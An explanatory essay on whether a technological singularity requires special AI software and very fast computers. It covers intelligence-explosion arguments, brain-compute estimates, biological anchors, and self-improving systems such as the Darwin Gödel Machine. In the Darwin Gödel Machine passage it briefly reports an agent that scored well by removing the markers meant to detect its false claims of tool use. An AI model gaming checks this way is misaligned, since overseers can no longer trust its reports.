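# Does a technological singularity need special AI software and very fast supercomputers?

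## The singularity claim and what it depends on

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technical progress speeds itself up so much that earlier trends no longer predict what follows. Most versions centre on artificial intelligence (AI). People build machines that are good at building machines, those machines build better ones, and progress speeds up as the cycle repeats. For decades, futurists and science-fiction writers discussed the idea more than academics did. By the summer of 2026, the heads of AI companies were applying the term to the present. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) quotes Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as saying that we are already in the singularity, while Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind spoke of its "foothills".

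Whether a technological singularity needs special AI software and very fast supercomputers depends on what each of these terms means. "Special software" could mean a program that rewrites its own code, or any program that does an AI researcher's job well. A "fast" computer could be one that finishes a single calculation quickly, or a warehouse of ordinary chips that gets through an enormous amount of work in a month. People use "singularity" for anything from a marked speed-up of AI research to growth without limit. Measurements now exist for some parts of the question, but for others there are only models, or arguments made before the machines they are about existed.

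### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, gave the argument in a few sentences, which come apart into five steps:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is, by definition, one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
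4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is thus the last invention people need ever make, provided it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

The argument depends mostly on the move from step 3 to step 4, where Good leaves the reader to infer that the design process repeats. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010) spelled out this step in *The Singularity*. A machine that is better than humans at design can design something better than the best machine humans could design. If humans designed that first machine, it can therefore design something better than itself, and its successor can do the same. Chalmers then restated the case as three premises: there will be AI of at least human level; it will soon lead to AI beyond the most intelligent human; and that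 will soon lead to AI as far beyond us as we are beyond mice. He qualified each premise with "absent defeaters", meaning things like a nuclear war or a decision to stop. He also pointed out that Good had assumed, without discussing it, that intelligence is a single quantity by which different systems can be ranked.

Even if all that is granted, an endless sequence of better machines need not be an explosion, because each step could be smaller or slower than the one before, so Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that there may be no explosion if new ideas become harder to find or if some scarce input holds up the process.

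The argument requires a machine that can design better machines, but it does not specify what program or computer would have that ability. Good offered no blueprint and said he would not discuss transistors or diodes.

He kept his guesses about the hardware separate from the argument, and none of its five steps depends on them. He expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a large artificial neural network, to learn from reward and correction much as a child does, and to be "ultraparallel", with a great many components working at once. He expected parallelism because the brain works that way. By his figures, the human cortex has about five billion neurons operating at the same time, so a computer that took one step at a time might fall short even if it pulsed a million times faster than a neuron. He wasn't certain of this, because neurons are unreliable and the brain spends part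 of its capacity on redundancy, so a machine with reliable parts might need far fewer operations.

### Vinge's definition and his four routes

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge is largely responsible for popularizing the word "singularity", in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (1993). He defined it as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", caused by technology creating entities with greater than human intelligence. Good had described a mechanism, whereas Vinge defined the singularity as the point where people can no longer predict events because something smarter than them is driving those events.

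Vinge saw four ways to reach superhuman intelligence. Computers might achieve it alone, or large computer networks might achieve it together with their users. Interfaces between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhuman. Biology might also improve the human brain directly. He thought that amplifying human intelligence was probably much easier than AI on its own, so his definition does not strictly require special AI software. But he wrote that every route except the biological one depends largely on better computers, and the steady trend in hardware led him to expect superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030.

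He thought that writing the software would be "a tricky process" with many false starts, so he expected intelligent machines to arrive only after hardware had become substantially more powerful than the brain.

Greater speed is different from greater intelligence. Vinge called a mind like ours that merely runs faster "weak superhumanity", and doubted that it would capture what matters. He suggested that a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand subjective years might never reach one human insight. Chalmers also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a speed explosion. In the speed version, which he takes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, human-level AIs need two years of their own working time to double the speed of computers. The first doubling takes two calendar years. The AIs then think twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months,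 and so on. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … adds up to four years, by which time speed would have passed every finite level, although physical limits would stop the process well before then. None of these AIs needs to be cleverer than the first. Chalmers concludes that either explosion could happen without the other, though the two would work well together.

### What the competing terms mean

In 2010, Chalmers distinguished three uses of "singularity." The loose sense covers any ever-faster technical change with unpredictable consequences. The sense he regards as core is Good's intelligence explosion. In the strict sense, speed and intelligence go to infinity. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects some of the criteria economists use. William Nordhaus set the threshold at economic growth of 20 percent a year, while Robin Hanson imagined a world economy with a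 doubling time between a week and a month.

The meaning of "intelligence explosion" has split in a similar way. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to the automation of AI research and development (R&D). Its authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and senior staff of OpenAI and Anthropic. The paper's web summary by GovAI, a governance research institute, defines the explosion as years of AI progress compressed "into months or less". Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term for capabilities that reach infinity in finite time.

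An AI system's capability can grow explosively without reaching a singularity, where it would become infinite at a finite time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) includes a formula that shows this. If capability A improves at a rate of A × log(A), it grows as a double exponential. Starting at 10, it passes 500 after one unit of time, 24 million after two and 10²⁰ after three. Most people would call that an explosion, but capability is still finite on every date.

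The most troublesome term is "recursive self-improvement", which always involves AI that contributes to making better AI but is otherwise used in different ways. According to a research note from METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, some writers apply it to any such feedback, some only to feedback strong enough for growth faster than exponential, and some only to AI that improves itself with no human help. The forum post *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?* also distinguishes an "easy" version, in which AI researchers replace human ones and build other, better AIs, from a "hard" version, in which a system makes a new version of itself with the same memories and goals but a more efficient design. Yudkowsky's older notion of a "seed AI", which Cunningham also quotes, was closer to the hard version, since it meant an AI designed for self-understanding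 and self-modification. Recursive self-improvement in that sense requires special software by definition, while the easy version requires only a system that is good at research, however it is built.

Cunningham and colleagues respond to the muddle by dropping the term from their technical claims and defining four narrower ones.

| Term | Definition | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback loop | What a system puts out today returns as an input tomorrow | Whether progress speeds up at all; most technologies have such loops |
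| R&D automatability | AI can, on its own, make technical improvements at least equal to those of human researchers, at equal cost | Whether companies actually hand over the work, and whether progress then accelerates |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute | How long it lasts; it may be a spurt |
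| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time | Which physical limit would intervene |

Whether recursive self-improvement has begun depends on how the term is defined. If any feedback counts, it has begun, since the GovAI page reports that in August 2026 AI systems at Anthropic were completing 26 percent of the company's internal AI R&D work with only high-level supervision, up from 1 percent five months earlier. Axios noted that same month that humans still choose the research goals and check the results, so it has not begun if the term means AI that develops its own successor without people. A middle definition requires the loop to be strong enough to keep speeding up by itself. Cunningham and colleagues tested this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that the institute Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks. They estimate that the loop sustains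 itself if a one-point gain on the index makes AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough figure for the period since coding agents appeared is 9 percent, which is too low to meet this definition, although they call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and see signs that the figure is rising.

### The loop

Underneath the vocabulary lies one cycle, which in its basic form looks like this:

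> research effort → better algorithms → more capable AI → more research effort
>
> (training compute also feeds into "more capable AI")

Human researchers and, increasingly, AI systems develop better algorithms, meaning better methods for building and running AI. Algorithms and computing power together produce a more capable system, which then joins in the research. If the system did not join in, this would be ordinary technical progress, in which people do the research without help from the product.

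"Compute" is the usual shorthand for computing power, and its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), one addition or multiplication of numbers in the format computers use for scientific work. FLOP measures an amount of calculation, while FLOP per second measures a rate. The difference matters for the supercomputer question. A job of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a machine running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second about 32 years. A thousand machines of the same speed would take about 12 days if the job divides cleanly among them.

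The loop uses compute in three ways. Training compute is used to build a released model by adjusting its internal numbers until it performs well. Inference compute is used to run the finished model, and it limits how many automated researchers can work at once and how long each can think. Experimental compute is used to try out ideas, most of which never reach a product. A laboratory could have plenty of one kind and too little of another, for instance if it runs thousands of automated researchers that then have to wait for chips to test their proposals.

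Researchers measure progress in algorithms by how little training compute is needed to reach a given level of capability, a measure called algorithmic efficiency. For example, OpenAI released the language model GPT-2 in 2019. Cunningham and colleagues report that by 2026, better algorithms had cut the training compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2 by a factor of 700, or roughly 2.5 times a year.

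The strength of each arrow is an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the other inputs stay fixed. With an elasticity of 0.5, one percent more input gives about 0.5 percent more output, and doubling the input gives only 1.4 times as much output. Elasticities multiply along a chain. Suppose one percent more algorithmic efficiency raised capability by 0.5 percent, and one percent more capability raised the rate of algorithmic improvement by 0.8 percent. One percent more efficiency would then raise the rate of improvement by 0.4 percent. One weak arrow can therefore make the whole loop weak, even if the others are strong. The numbers in this example are invented, and good estimates of the real ones are scarce.

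### Necessary, sufficient, or only faster

We can ask whether particular software or hardware is necessary for an intelligence explosion, meaning that none could happen without it, and whether it is sufficient to guarantee one. We can also ask how it affects speed, since something neither necessary nor sufficient could still determine whether the explosion takes months or decades. Much of the disagreement about the singularity comes from people who answer one of these questions and think they have answered another.

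The self-improvement loop needs only AI that is good at finding better algorithms. Good offered ultraintelligence as sufficient for an intelligence explosion, though readers easily take it as necessary too. Cunningham and colleagues show that a "narrow" ability to find better algorithms could speed up algorithmic progress without a matching acceleration in the wider economy. That would meet some definitions of an intelligence explosion but would hardly be a singularity in Vinge's sense.

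The condition now usually proposed as sufficient for a singularity is full automation of AI research, in which AI does every task of researchers and engineers at least as well as they do and at no greater cost. The GovAI page argues that because AI can be copied, automation could add the equivalent of millions of researchers to a frontier workforce of only thousands. It cites preliminary evidence that this would overcome both diminishing returns and the tasks that resist automation. Cunningham and colleagues accept that it might, but they deny that automation alone guarantees this, because the added researchers may all have to wait for the same compute to run their experiments.

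Whether speed is necessary depends on how an intelligence explosion is defined. If it means years of progress in months, faster machines only make it happen sooner or more steeply. Growth to infinity in finite time does require speed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that the time for one trip around the loop must shrink rapidly towards zero, so every step in the loop must speed up, including the experiments and the training runs.

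Vinge and Chalmers could both be right about hardware, although they seem to disagree. Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI before computers matched the power of the brain. Chalmers thought the biggest bottleneck was software, since nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms, so he distrusted forecasts that extrapolate hardware trends. Human-level AI may require a certain amount of computing power, and the software may still take decades to develop after that power is available.

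## Computing power compared with the human brain

Some forecasters have argued that once computers are powerful enough, the software will follow fairly soon. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, attribute this argument to Vinge, the roboticist Hans Moravec and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff. They state it as two premises and a conclusion:

1. Hardware will keep improving exponentially, so computing power beyond that of the human brain will become cheap within several decades.
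2. If such power is cheap, people will probably develop the software for human-level AI, and then for superhuman AI, within another two decades.
3. Human-level AI will therefore probably exist before 2060.

Anders Sandberg's blog summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), adds the step from human-level AI to an intelligence explosion. The reasons for this step are that people could copy a skilled AI and run it fast, and that evolution did not shape humans to be good at AI research. Sandberg finds the step moderately plausible and the hardware premise more plausible. Critics usually attack the second premise, because having a powerful machine doesn't mean knowing how to program it.

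### The hardware argument in numbers

Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, guessed that hardware with the power of one brain cost about $10 million and that the price halved every four years. Ten thousand such machines, enough in his view to equal the world's computer scientists, would have cost $100 billion in 1985 and would cost about $100 million forty years later. From then on, the machines would help to make computers cheaper. He described this with two equations, in which *c* is the size of the research community, human and artificial, and *x* is the computing power a dollar buys:

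> growth of *c* per year = *R* × *x*
>
> proportional growth of *x* per year = *A* × *c*

*R* is yearly spending on AI researchers, and Solomonoff set *A* so that human scientists alone (*c* = 1) would double *x*, the computing power per dollar, every four years. More researchers make computing cheaper, so the same money then buys more AI researchers. If a year's spending at starting prices buys AI researchers equal to a tenth of the original community, *c*, the relative size of the whole community, reaches infinity after about 11 years. Solomonoff thought the infinity meant that the equations break down near that point, and he claimed only that growth would be at least a hundredfold.

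In this model, all the acceleration comes from cheaper hardware, and the software never improves after the first human-level machine exists. But Solomonoff did not think hardware would produce that first machine. He called a general theory of problem solving the "most critical bottleneck" and thought developing one might take from one to fifty years.

*When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998) gives a more direct reason to expect software to follow hardware. It compares thirty years of robot vision with the speed of the computers involved, measured in millions of instructions per second (MIPS). A 1 MIPS computer could track a white line, a 100 MIPS computer could follow a road, and a 1,000 MIPS computer could perceive three-dimensional space coarsely. Moravec also argued that AI started slowly because its programs ran at about 1 MIPS from 1960 to 1990. Computers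 in general became about 100,000 times more powerful over that period, but shrinking budgets pushed AI researchers onto cheaper machines.

Sandberg and Shulman, however, found only a weak link between hardware and AI performance in many fields, and software improvements often produced larger gains. Sandberg writes that since 1970 hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without an equally radical gain in machine intelligence. But if Moravec is right, AI programs received almost none of that hardware growth during the first twenty years, so the comparison is weaker evidence against the importance of hardware than it seems.

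### How to estimate what a brain does

Moravec started with the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because people understood it better than the rest of the brain and had written robot vision programs that did similar work. His calculation has four steps:

1. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second.
2. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
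3. Matching the retina therefore takes a billion instructions per second, or 1,000 MIPS.
4. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it takes 100 million MIPS, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

Moravec checked his estimate of the brain's computing power against Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue's specialized chips did the work of a general-purpose computer running at 3 million MIPS, about a thirtieth of the brain estimate. Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, but that fraction is a guess, so the check is weak.

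The estimate depends heavily on how one scales up from the retina to the whole brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec recalls an earlier estimate that started from the same billion operations but scaled up by the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³, ten times lower.

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil estimated that a functional simulation, which reproduces what each brain region does, would need 10¹⁶ calculations per second. Simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would need about 10¹⁹. He reached the larger number by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 1,000 connections each, 100 signals per second through each connection, and 1,000 calculations per signal. However, in an interview about his 2024 book, he told Science Friday that he had estimated about a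 trillion (10¹²) calculations per second to achieve what humans can do, which is one ten-thousandth of his lower 2005 figure.

The most thorough review is *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for the foundation Open Philanthropy, consulted more than 30 experts. He gave most weight to a method that estimates the computation needed to model the signals between brain cells. The shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith, 2020), gives the arithmetic. The brain has 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, the connections between neurons, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second, so 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ signals cross synapses every second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per signal, modelling them takes 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Modelling what determines whether each neuron fires takes 100 to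 a million FLOP/s per neuron, which gives the same range for 10¹¹ neurons.

Kurzweil's detailed figure is so much higher mainly because he assumed at least a hundred times as many signals per connection and at least ten times as many calculations per signal. Neither assumption follows from a measurement of how detailed a brain model must be to produce intelligence. Neuroscientists can't yet reliably measure how a neuron turns inputs into outputs in a behaving animal, so they can't say which details a model may leave out.

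Retina estimates vary for a similar reason. Moravec assumed that the retina detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light. Artificial neural networks that predict the retina's output use about 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, at least ten thousand times his figure. Carlsmith found that the brain could be equivalent to between a thousand and a million retinas, depending on whether they are compared by mass, volume, neurons, synapses or energy use. Scaling up the networks' figures gives 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ FLOP/s for the whole brain, while scaling up Moravec's gives 10¹² to 10¹⁵. Carlsmith gives the higher range little weight because the networks may do far more arithmetic than the task requires.

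Another approach is to calculate limits from the brain's power supply, which is about 20 watts. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and Carlsmith uses it to calculate that an ideal computer with the same power supply could perform about 7 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. Ralph Merkle's *Brain limits* starts from the energy a nerve uses to pass an impulse along one millimetre of fibre, and concludes that a 10-watt brain can do at most 2 × 10¹⁵ such steps per second. Merkle's limit is more than a million times lower because it counts events in real nerves, whereas Carlsmith's counts arithmetic operations on an ideal computer.

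Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to do what the brain does, given the right software. He put the chance that the task requires more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10 percent. These are personal judgements, and he says that neuroscientists have no consensus. They are also estimates of how much computing power is enough, and the minimum may be much lower. Carlsmith compares the problem to counting the bricks in an old bridge to learn how many are enough to build one, when a better design might use fewer.

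### A computer cluster measured in brains

A company with 200,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that AI companies use, could perform 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s if each chip performed 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. If a brain performs the equivalent of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, these chips would equal the computing power of 200,000 brains. The other estimates give very different numbers of brains, even if we treat Moravec's instructions and Kurzweil's calculations as FLOP.

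| Estimate | Operations per second for one brain | Brains in the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Moravec, retina scaled by neurons | 10¹³ | 20 million |
| Moravec, retina scaled by size | 10¹⁴ | 2 million |
| Carlsmith, range for signals between cells | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ | 20 million to 2,000 |
| Carlsmith, more likely than not enough | 10¹⁵ | 200,000 |
| Kurzweil, functional simulation | 10¹⁶ | 20,000 |
| Kurzweil, every neuron and connection | 10¹⁹ | 20 |
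| Carlsmith, less than 10% chance of needing more | 10²¹ | 0.2 |

The count of 200,000 brains is also based on every chip running at its full rated speed. In practice, chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for one another. If the software kept them only 40 percent busy, the cluster would have the computing power of 80,000 brains.

Memory could cut the number much further. Moravec allowed one byte for each of 100 trillion synapses, or 100 terabytes per brain. If each accelerator had 100 gigabytes of fast memory, one brain would fill a thousand of them, and the cluster would have room for only 200 different brains. Identical copies could share much of the stored information, so the limit would be looser for 200,000 copies of one AI. Carlsmith mentions a brain simulation by Eugene Izhikevich that ran into this problem. Storing its connections would have taken 10,000 terabytes, more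 memory than Izhikevich had, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

Brains and computers can also be compared by bandwidth, the rate at which information moves between the parts of a machine. The research group AI Impacts tried this using traversed edges per second (TEPS), the number of links in a network that a machine can follow each second. Its *Brain performance in TEPS* puts the brain between 0.18 × 10¹⁴ and 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS. Leading supercomputers had about 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS, so by Carlsmith's account a supercomputer that communicated as well as a brain would run at 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. A cluster with the same ratio would match roughly 700 to 20,000 brains. Carlsmith did not vet these estimates, but they suggest that counting arithmetic alone overstates computers' power relative to the brain.

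All these figures cover only the computing power needed to run a finished mind, and their largest omission is the computation needed to train it. Carlsmith cites an image-recognition network that used about 10¹⁰ FLOP to classify a picture and 10¹⁹ FLOP, a billion times as much, to train. Moravec had anticipated a similar gap in 1998, when he suggested that factory supercomputers with a thousand times the power of a robot's own processor would train the software and then copy it into many robots.

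### Biological anchors

If training turns computing power into software, a forecaster can try to estimate how much training human-level software would take. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, tried this in a draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020). TAI stands for transformative AI. *Forecasting Transformative AI*, a plain-language summary of her method, describes it as AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future.

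Her method compares the compute needed to train such a system with the compute that the largest project can afford. The amount needed falls as algorithms improve, while the affordable amount rises with budgets and with the number of FLOP a dollar buys. Transformative AI becomes feasible when the affordable amount reaches the amount needed.

Nobody knew how much compute a transformative model would need, so Cotra looked for comparisons in biology. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023) describes the six frameworks she used to estimate it, assuming the architectures and algorithms of 2020. One counts the computation involved in evolving the brain, and another counts the computation a single brain does while a person grows up. Others assume a neural network that does about as much computation as the brain and estimate how much data it would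 need. That amount depends heavily on the task, because a system learns slowly if it has to wait months or years to find out whether it acted well.

Such comparisons give enormously different results, but the one based on a single life is easy to work out. Thirty years is about a billion seconds, so a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would perform roughly 10²⁴ FLOP. The cluster above could do as much in about 83 minutes at full speed. GPT-3, the most advanced language model of 2020, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, a tenth of the brain's 30-year total, but was much less than a tenth as capable as an adult. Either present training methods produce much less learning per operation than the brain does, or evolution had already supplied a large part of human ability before birth.

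Cotra spread her probability across the frameworks, and *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* gives her original median for transformative AI as about 2050. The blogger Scott Alexander revisited the report in 2026 in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* and judged its premises impressively correct but its conclusion twenty years too late. Transformative AI had not yet arrived, so he was judging her forecast against newer forecasts.

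In a review quoted under the forum post *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Alexander traces the error in Cotra's forecast to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She came close on spending and the price of computation, so she roughly predicted the boom in giant data centres. But she expected algorithms to improve by about 30 percent a year, and they actually improved by about 200 percent. Over five years, 30 percent annual growth multiplies efficiency by less than four, while 200 percent multiplies it by 243. Her figure came mainly from a study of one image-recognition task on which researchers had already made the easy gains. Progress was up to ten times faster on harder tasks, which had more room for improvement.

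*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* is more critical, arguing that estimating the compute needed for human-level AI was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. This objection is difficult to settle while nobody has built such a system. Faster algorithms would have brought her date forward even if her 2020 requirement was right, so an early arrival alone could not show which part of the calculation had failed. The review does establish that someone could forecast the hardware well and still miss the date because of the software, even with a method that tried to measure software in units of compute.

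### If the software comes last

Shulman and Sandberg asked what would happen if hardware advanced quickly and software were the last requirement for AI. Software research may depend on rare insights and on experiments that must be done one after another. Sandberg doubts that 10,000 people working for one year could make more progress than 1,000 people working on the same problem for ten. If research is limited in this way, computers could exceed the brain's computing power long before anyone discovers how to make one think.

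The speed of an intelligence explosion depends on how much computing power is available when human-level AI is first developed. Suppose the first such AI arrives early, and its makers can afford only enough computing power to run one copy. If affordable computing power doubles every two years, they can run two copies after two years and 32 after ten. At least at first, the explosion can go no faster than the growth of hardware. If the software instead arrives twenty years later, affordable computing power will have doubled ten times, and the same project can run 1,024 copies on the first day.

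This surplus is known as a "hardware overhang". Its owners could use it to run more copies of an AI, a larger AI or a faster one, and Salamon (2011) made the same point about speed. Shulman and Sandberg conclude that optimists about software should expect an early and fairly gradual singularity, while pessimists should expect a late and sudden one. They think it is hard to argue coherently for a singularity that is both late and gradual. The late, sudden singularity worries them more, because few people would be prepared for success after decades of disappointment.

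The early version looks less gradual when we account for training. Shulman and Sandberg assumed that the first human-level AI would need nearly all the available hardware to run. With present methods, it would need that hardware to train, and when training ended, the same machines would be free to run copies. If the AI ran at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and its makers had trained it on the cluster in the example, they could run up to 200,000 copies at once, subject to memory and bandwidth limits. A large surplus of hardware can therefore exist even if nobody has had to wait for the software.

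The late version also needs adjusting. It treats software as an insight that could arrive at any time, regardless of the hardware available. If the software comes from training, more hardware makes it arrive sooner, so a surplus of several decades is harder to build up. The argument still works for a discovery that suddenly makes existing chips far more productive, because every chip in service would benefit at once.

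### Brain-level power without brain-level software

Computers reached many of the estimates of the brain's computing power years ago. Carlsmith noted in 2020 that a V100, an accelerator that cost about $10,000, could perform up to 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, which is Moravec's figure for the whole brain. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, which cost about $1 billion, ran at 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, forty times Kurzweil's figure for a functional simulation and above the top of Carlsmith's main range. In 2020, no AI running on either machine could do an AI researcher's work. If those estimates are even roughly right, computing power alone was not enough.

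A defender of the hardware argument could reply that its second premise is about cheap computing power and allows two decades for the software. Moravec never expected anyone to use a supercomputer to imitate one person, and his target was a machine costing about $1,000. On Science Friday, Kurzweil said the latest point on his price graph was 135 billion calculations per second per dollar, or about 1.35 × 10¹⁴ per second for $1,000. That exceeds Moravec's estimate but is only about 1/75 of Kurzweil's own figure from 2005. By Moravec's measure, the two decades have only recently begun, and AI systems already do some of the research at AI companies. The premise's timing may turn out to be right, although the premise leaves out how the software would come about.

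The same record cannot show whether brain-level power is necessary. The AI systems that now help with research were trained on clusters with far more computing power than most estimates of the brain's, as one would expect from the hardware argument. But their developers were competing to build the most capable systems they could and had little reason to find out how small a computer would be enough.

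## What the software would have to do, and how far present systems do it

Researchers have proposed several kinds of AI software that might do the research that leads to better AI. Some would have to be designed for self-improvement from the start, while others are general systems that people could use for AI research.

### Programs that rewrite or copy a mind

The seed AI that Eliezer Yudkowsky described in 2001 belongs to the first group. Cunningham and colleagues credit him with popularising the phrase "recursive self-improvement". A seed AI would start well below human ability. It would inspect part of its own code, write a better version, test it and install it, while its programmers did the work it could not yet do. If the new code made it a better programmer, it could rewrite parts that had been too difficult before.

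A program gains little from access to its own code if it can't tell which changes would help. Around 1980 the computer scientist Douglas Lenat built Eurisko, which worked with rules of thumb and could change the rules it used to find new ones. It designed a fleet that won a wargame tournament in 1981, but its changes to itself did not lead to enough further changes to keep the process going. Yudkowsky, writing in 2008, thought Eurisko lacked the abstract insight that lets people skip most of the bad options.

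In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a strict solution to that problem, the Gödel machine, which changes its code only after proving that the change is worthwhile. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program and a set of axioms. The axioms describe its hardware, its own code, what it knows about its surroundings and how it measures success. One part of the program works on the task at hand while another searches through possible proofs. The machine rewrites itself when it finds a proof of this statement:

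> expected success if it switches to the new code now > expected success if it keeps the old code and continues searching

The right-hand side includes any better rewrite the machine might find later, so a proof also rules out a small gain now blocking a larger one. The proof searcher is also code, and the machine can rewrite it under the same rule.

Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits the Gödel machine. Any consistent set of axioms that covers arithmetic, and that a program can list, can't prove some true statements, so the machine may have to skip some useful changes because it can't prove they are useful. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described a related difficulty in 2013. To approve a successor that also acts on proofs, the machine would ideally prove that whatever the successor proves is true. Martin Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind can't prove that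 in general about its own proofs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found only partial solutions.

The practical obstacle is more serious. Nobody knows how to write axioms from which a machine could prove that a change to a large neural network will make the network a better researcher, so AI developers try changes and see whether they help.

Whole brain emulation would not require anyone to understand intelligence. Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom laid out the steps in a 2008 roadmap. A laboratory would scan a brain finely enough to trace its cells and their connections, turn the images into a model of every neuron, and run the model on a computer. If the scanned person was a good AI researcher, the emulation should be one too, and whoever ran it could copy it or speed it up.

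Brain emulation is far behind the other routes. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. A wiring diagram also leaves out much of what an emulation would need, such as how each connection changes with experience.

### Language models that improve programs

A large language model learns to predict text, and its developers then train it further to follow instructions and solve problems. Such models can easily produce plausible changes to a program. Most of the changes may be useless, but that matters little if a computer can test them quickly.

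AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, works this way. A person supplies a working program, marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change, and adds a second program that scores the results. Google's Gemini models suggest edits. AlphaEvolve runs each edited program, stores the successful ones and includes some of them in its next request to Gemini, so that later suggestions can build on earlier ones. One edit made a calculation used in training Gemini 23 percent faster, which cut the total training time by 1 percent. Gemini therefore helped, in a small way, to shorten the training of its own successors.

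The Darwin Gödel Machine, built by Jenny Zhang and colleagues in the same year, applies the search to its own code. It is a coding agent, a language model connected to tools for reading files, editing them and running programs. The agent edits the code of its own tools and instructions, and the system then runs a programming test on each new version, in place of Schmidhuber's proof. The system also keeps weaker versions, because changes to a weak version may eventually produce a strong one.

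Over 80 rounds, its score on SWE-bench, a set of real software bugs to fix, rose from 20 to 50 percent. The language model inside the agent stayed the same throughout, so all of the gain came from using it better, and there is presumably a limit to that. The experiment also showed a weakness of replacing proofs with tests. When the researchers tried to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used tools, one version scored well by removing the markers used to detect the false claims.

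Teams of research agents take on more of the work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes an experiment, published in April 2026, in which several agents running on the company's Claude model investigated an open problem in AI safety, whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings with one another. The weak supervisor alone performed worse than the strong model trained on correct answers, and the agents' score was the share of that gap they recovered.

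Two human researchers recovered about 23 percent of the gap in roughly a week, and the agents recovered 97 percent. The agents took 800 hours in total, about ten times what two people work in a 40-hour week, but their computing cost $18,000, or only about $22.50 per agent-hour. The method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rule.

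### The full research cycle

A Gödel machine, a brain emulation and a team of language-model agents have almost nothing in common internally. Any of them could complete the loop in which AI builds better AI if it did all the work of AI research, but not if it left out a part that nobody else could do. The requirement is therefore about what the software does, and its design matters only because some designs may be unable to do it.

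The software would have to do more than write code. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) divides the work into six phases, using a classification by Epoch AI. The phases differ in how soon anyone learns whether the work was good, roughly as follows.

| Phase | What it covers | When the quality of the work becomes clear |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources | Often months later, if ever |
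| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications | After someone builds and tries them |
| Build | Code and datasets | Within minutes for code with good tests |
| Run | Training and evaluation runs, hardware, serving models to users | At once for a crash, days later for a subtle fault |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work | After further experiments |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions | When colleagues rely on them |

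Epoch AI also has a scale for how far AI has taken over a task, from AL0, with no AI involved, to AL5, with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, an AL5 system in AI research would notice a problem, work out what to do, develop and test a solution, and deploy it. At AL4, the system can do most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, and at AL3 it does large pieces under close direction.

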